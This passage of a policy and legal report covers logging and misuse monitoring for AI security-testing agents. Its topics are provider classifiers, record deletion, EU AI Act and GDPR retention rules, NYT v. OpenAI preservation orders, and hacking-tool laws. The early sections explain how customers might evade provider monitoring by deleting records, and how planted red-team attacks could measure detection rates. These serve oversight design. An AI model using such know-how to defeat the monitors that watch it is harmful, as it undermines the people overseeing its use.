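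OpenAI could suspend a customer whose records are missing, or at least ask for an explanation. It would have to allow for accidents, since a badly configured backup can delete files. One missing record is weak evidence of concealment, but losing only the records that led to a serious alert would be hard to explain innocently. A storage setting that stops even the owner from deleting a file before a fixed date would be better than relying on the customer's promise to keep records or its explanation for losing them.

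Anthropic's announcement promises customers control over storage and access but doesn't mention a penalty for deleting data early. If a customer deleted each day's records at midnight, the software could no longer connect Monday's requests with Thursday's. Anthropic argues that effective detection needs data stored for "a meaningful period of time", so it presumably has to enforce a minimum storage period.

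### Detection rates

Neither company's announcement includes a detection rate or a false alarm rate. When asked about the design, OpenAI promised a white paper and regular updates for customers. Anthropic points to the many companies that helped it design the system, and publishes their praise. These endorsements are good evidence that the system meets the banks' privacy requirements, but poor evidence that it catches attackers, because a customer cannot know what the software missed.

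The privacy protections also make the classifiers' error rates harder to measure. A provider that can read flagged text can count how many alarms were correct and use the mistakes to improve its classifiers. If only the customer can read the text, the provider has to rely on the customer to report whether each alarm was correct, and a dishonest customer would report that every alarm was false. Missed attacks are even harder to count because nobody looks at sessions that raised no alarm. Customers' staff could review a random sample of sessions to give a rough estimate, but attacks are so rare that even a large sample might contain none.

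Planted attacks would be a better test. A customer could agree to let an outside team use its account to imitate a thief, a rogue employee and a dishonest company. The team would work in an isolated network, without warning the provider's monitoring staff, and would know how many attacks it had made. If the software caught 80 out of 100, the true rate for attacks of that kind would probably be between about 71% and 87%. The team could also count the alarms raised during a month of ordinary authorised work. Real criminals might use methods that the team hadn't thought of, so the measured detection rate would be somewhat too high. The companies could publish it without revealing any customer's text or the details of a classifier.

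## Legal duties to keep records and legal limits on keeping them

A model provider and its customer can agree on how long to store records, but the law can override their agreement. Some laws require organisations to keep logs, while others require them to delete personal data they no longer need. A court can also order a company to keep data it promised to delete.

### The EU AI Act's logging rules

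The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Its logging rules apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The Act calls the company that develops a system the provider, and an organisation that uses it the deployer. For a security-testing agent, the provider would usually be the vendor and the deployer would usually be the testing firm.

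| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Vendor | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Vendor | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs that help people spot risks and major changes to the system, and that help the vendor and the deployer monitor it, according to Claw Times' *EU AI Act Annex III logging deadline*. Article 12 sets no general format and doesn't mention tampering, so an ordinary file that the deployer can edit might satisfy it.

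Six months is the minimum retention period, and a system's purpose may require a longer one. A deployer that relied on Claude Code's default of 30 days for local transcripts would not meet the minimum. But the European Commission's *Article 26* covers only logs that the system generates and the deployer controls, and it doesn't expressly forbid the deployer from switching logging off. Such a ban would have to come from the vendor's instructions, which the Act requires deployers to follow, so a vendor that offers an off switch should explain when customers may use it.

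The EU AI Act's logging rules do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. Leaseurope's *New application dates* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. Violations can then cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*.

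Most security-testing agents probably fall outside these rules. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include penetration testing, and although it includes safety components of critical infrastructure, the preamble excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity. An agent could still become high-risk if, for example, an employer has it send staff fake phishing emails and uses the results to decide on promotions, because evaluating workers is on the list. The European Commission published draft guidelines on classification in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, and the final version may settle some borderline cases. For now, a tester's duty to keep a log comes mainly from the client's contract or, in tests of banks, from financial regulation.

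### A stranger's medical record in a test log

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, organisations may collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, a principle called data minimisation, and must not keep it in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires. The AI Act's six-month minimum retention period does not apply where data-protection law provides otherwise. In practice, the minimum still gives deployers a "legal baseline" for their retention schedules, as datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging Under the EU AI Act* puts it. A tester outside the AI Act has no such baseline and must justify the retention period some other way.

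Suppose a hospital hires a tester, whose agent opens a patient's file to prove that it can. The agent's log now contains the name, diagnosis and medication of a patient who has never heard of the tester. The GDPR gives health data extra protection, so the tester needs a specific legal ground for keeping the data.

The tester probably never needed the diagnosis. The agent could have opened a dummy file that the hospital had planted, or recorded only the real file's number. If the log already includes the contents, the tester should remove them and keep a short entry recording that the agent opened patient file 8841 with a nurse's account at 14:20 and that the tester deleted the contents the next day. This entry is still personal data because the hospital can link the number to the patient, but it reveals much less. The tester also has to deal with other copies, such as those in backups and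 the provider log.

If patient files later turn up for sale and the hospital blames the tester, the short log entry may be enough for the tester's defense, since the hospital still has the original file. If they disagree about exactly what the agent copied, the tester may need the contents. The GDPR allows people to keep health data they need for a legal claim. The tester should then restrict access to the copy and delete it once the claim is over.

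Deleting the whole entry would be a mistake because the patient also has an interest in it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the Finnish bank Pankki S, that people can find out when and why someone consulted their data, though usually not which employee did. Data minimisation is therefore a poor argument for having no log, although it is a good one for leaving diagnoses out.

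### New York Times v. OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles to train models, and other publishers brought similar claims. The publishers wanted ChatGPT conversations as evidence because they might show the model reproducing articles. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", including chats that users had chosen to delete.

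The order covered most ChatGPT plans and the API. It didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers using zero data retention (ZDR), as OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains. OpenAI argued that the order conflicted with the GDPR. According to Dataconomy, District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the argument and pointed out that OpenAI's own terms allowed it to preserve data for legal reasons.

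OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025 under the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025). But OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also had to continue preserving data from accounts linked to website domains that the publishers had identified.

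The publishers also wanted to read the conversations, and OpenAI says they first demanded 1.4 billion. The Decoder reported that the two sides later argued over whether to use a sample of 120 million or 20 million, and that OpenAI cited a computer scientist who considered 20 million statistically valid. On 7 November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI wanted to search them itself and produce only those that involved the publishers' work. Stein rejected that proposal and OpenAI's privacy objection in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it had a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing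 protected text.

OpenAI now uses the sample of 20 million conversations in its defence. Its expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in them, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is about one per 830,000 conversations, which supports OpenAI's argument that reproduction is rare. But OpenAI keeps tens of billions of conversations, and at that rate every ten billion would contain about 12,000 reproductions.

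In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of deleting chat logs and concealing for two years that it had tools to search its data, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported on 2 November that the parties were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, which could decide issues without a trial.

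### Why the case made storing nothing more attractive

The preservation order didn't cover data that OpenAI had never stored. A company that used the ordinary API could no longer promise its customers that their text would be gone from OpenAI's systems after 30 days, while a company with zero data retention (ZDR) still could. In June 2025 Willison called the order a "massive competitive disadvantage" for OpenAI and suggested that paying API customers might switch to providers the order didn't affect. His reasoning is convincing, but there seem to be no published figures on how many customers switched or applied for ZDR because of the order.

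A court could still order a provider with zero data retention (ZDR) to keep records. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), a US court ordered TorrentSpy, a search site for file sharing, to start recording data about users' requests that a server had held only briefly in memory. A ZDR provider also holds prompts in memory while it processes them, so a litigant could ask for a similar order. The provider would have a good objection if the order would expose thousands of customers who had nothing to do with the case.

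### When is it a crime to make a hacking tool?

Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 and section 202c of the German Criminal Code both make it a crime to supply some hacking tools, punishable by up to two years in prison. The two laws differ in how much liability depends on the tool itself.

| | UK, section 3A | Germany, section 202c |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | Any program can count | The program's purpose must be to commit certain computer crimes |
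| The supplier's state of mind | Intends criminal use, or believes it is likely | At least accepts that they are helping to prepare such a crime |
| Tools that suit both lawful and criminal work | Covered if the supplier has that intention or belief | Not covered merely because criminals could use them |

In 2009, Germany's Constitutional Court declined to hear complaints against section 202c. It explained that the section covers a program only if someone developed or modified it for criminal use and that purpose is visible from the outside.

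A developer might publish an agent for authorised tests, then learn that intruders are downloading it. In Germany, the developer is probably still within the law because the tool's purpose hasn't changed. In the UK, continuing to supply it could be a crime if the developer believes it is likely to be used in an offence. "Likely" is hard to apply to a popular tool, because its developer can be almost certain that somebody will misuse it while believing that nearly every user is honest. The Crown Prosecution Service, which brings most prosecutions in England and Wales, tells its lawyers to consider whether a tool is widely used for legitimate purposes and sold through legitimate channels. This guidance helps an established product like Cobalt Strike more than a new open-source agent with no known customers.

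### Can a missing log prove intent?

Neither law mentions logs, but a court can consider a missing log along with the other evidence. How much a missing log proves depends on how many honest users also lack one. Suppose 1% of a tool's users are intruders, and 80% of the intruders and 20% of the honest users turn logging off. A user with logging off has only about a 4% chance of being an intruder.

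Timing can make missing logs much stronger evidence of wrongdoing. Someone who deleted a single night's log after the police called would have a harder time giving an innocent explanation than a tester who turns logging off for every job to protect clients' secrets.

In US civil courts, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) applies when a party loses electronic data that it had a duty to preserve. The judge can tell the jury to presume that the data was unfavourable to that party, but only after finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of it. The rule doesn't punish a tester who never created a log and had no duty to. The agreement that ended OpenAI's preservation order left the company's obligations under this rule in place.

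A toolmaker's statements to customers are probably better evidence of its intent than a logging switch. Advertising a stealth mode for testing a client's defenders is consistent with lawful work, but advertising automatic log deletion as protection from the police would be much harder to defend.

### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a privacy tool that pools cryptocurrency deposits so that outsiders can't easily match them to withdrawals. The US Treasury sanctioned it in 2022. Investigators had concluded that criminals used it to launder more than $7 billion, including $455 million stolen by the North Korean hacking group Lazarus, according to the law firm Willkie (2025).

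In November 2024 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by sanctioning Tornado Cash's self-executing blockchain programs that nobody could change. The court held that these programs weren't property because nobody could own them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

That ruling protected the code, but its developers could still be prosecuted. In August 2025 a jury convicted one of them, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but couldn't agree on the money-laundering and sanctions charges. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that a retrial on those charges is due to begin on 26 April 2027, and that Storm's request for an acquittal is still pending.

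The case is a weak guide for makers of AI agents. The Fifth Circuit interpreted a sanctions law rather than a law on hacking tools, and its argument about ownership wouldn't help a company that runs its agent on its own servers. Storm's conviction isn't final, and the law behind it covers moving money, which has no obvious counterpart in security testing. Neither the ruling nor the conviction makes it a crime to publish software that keeps no logs.

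### The Pall Mall Process

The Pall Mall Process is a diplomatic effort, led by Britain and France, to curb irresponsible use of commercial intrusion tools such as spyware. It began in February 2024 and has produced voluntary rules for governments and, since November 2026, for companies.

The UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) recommends that governments follow and record a clear process for authorising the use of these tools. It also recommends review by a court, legislature or other independent body with enough resources and technical knowledge to understand the tools. These recommendations are sensible, but the record they describe covers the decision to use a tool, not what the tool then did. The code's most useful recommendation for security testers is that governments define legitimate penetration testing and red teaming.

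By July 2026, 27 countries had signed the code. *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) notes that Israel and India, where several vendors are based, weren't taking part, and that the code has no way to hold governments to their commitments. The code also doesn't cover tools that governments develop themselves.

The guidelines for companies, published on 11 November 2026, ask businesses to vet customers, build in safeguards against misuse, monitor and report abuse, and stop sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk. Martin (2026) reports in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* that 14 governments endorsed them, although 43 countries sent representatives to the conference. The signatories include Britain, France, the US, Germany, Japan and Italy. Italy's intelligence agencies had refused an inspection of their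 Graphite logs.

Only governments endorsed the guidelines. Twenty-seven businesses had answered a consultation on the guidelines, but that didn't commit them to anything. A lawyer at the digital rights group Access Now said civil society groups had wanted mandatory "kill switches" and more transparency (quoted in Starks, 2026, *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*).

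The guidelines carry no penalties, so any pressure on companies will have to come from the governments that buy these tools and license their export. A government could buy only tools that keep logs users can't alter. But those logs would also record the government's own conduct, so it has a reason not to require them.
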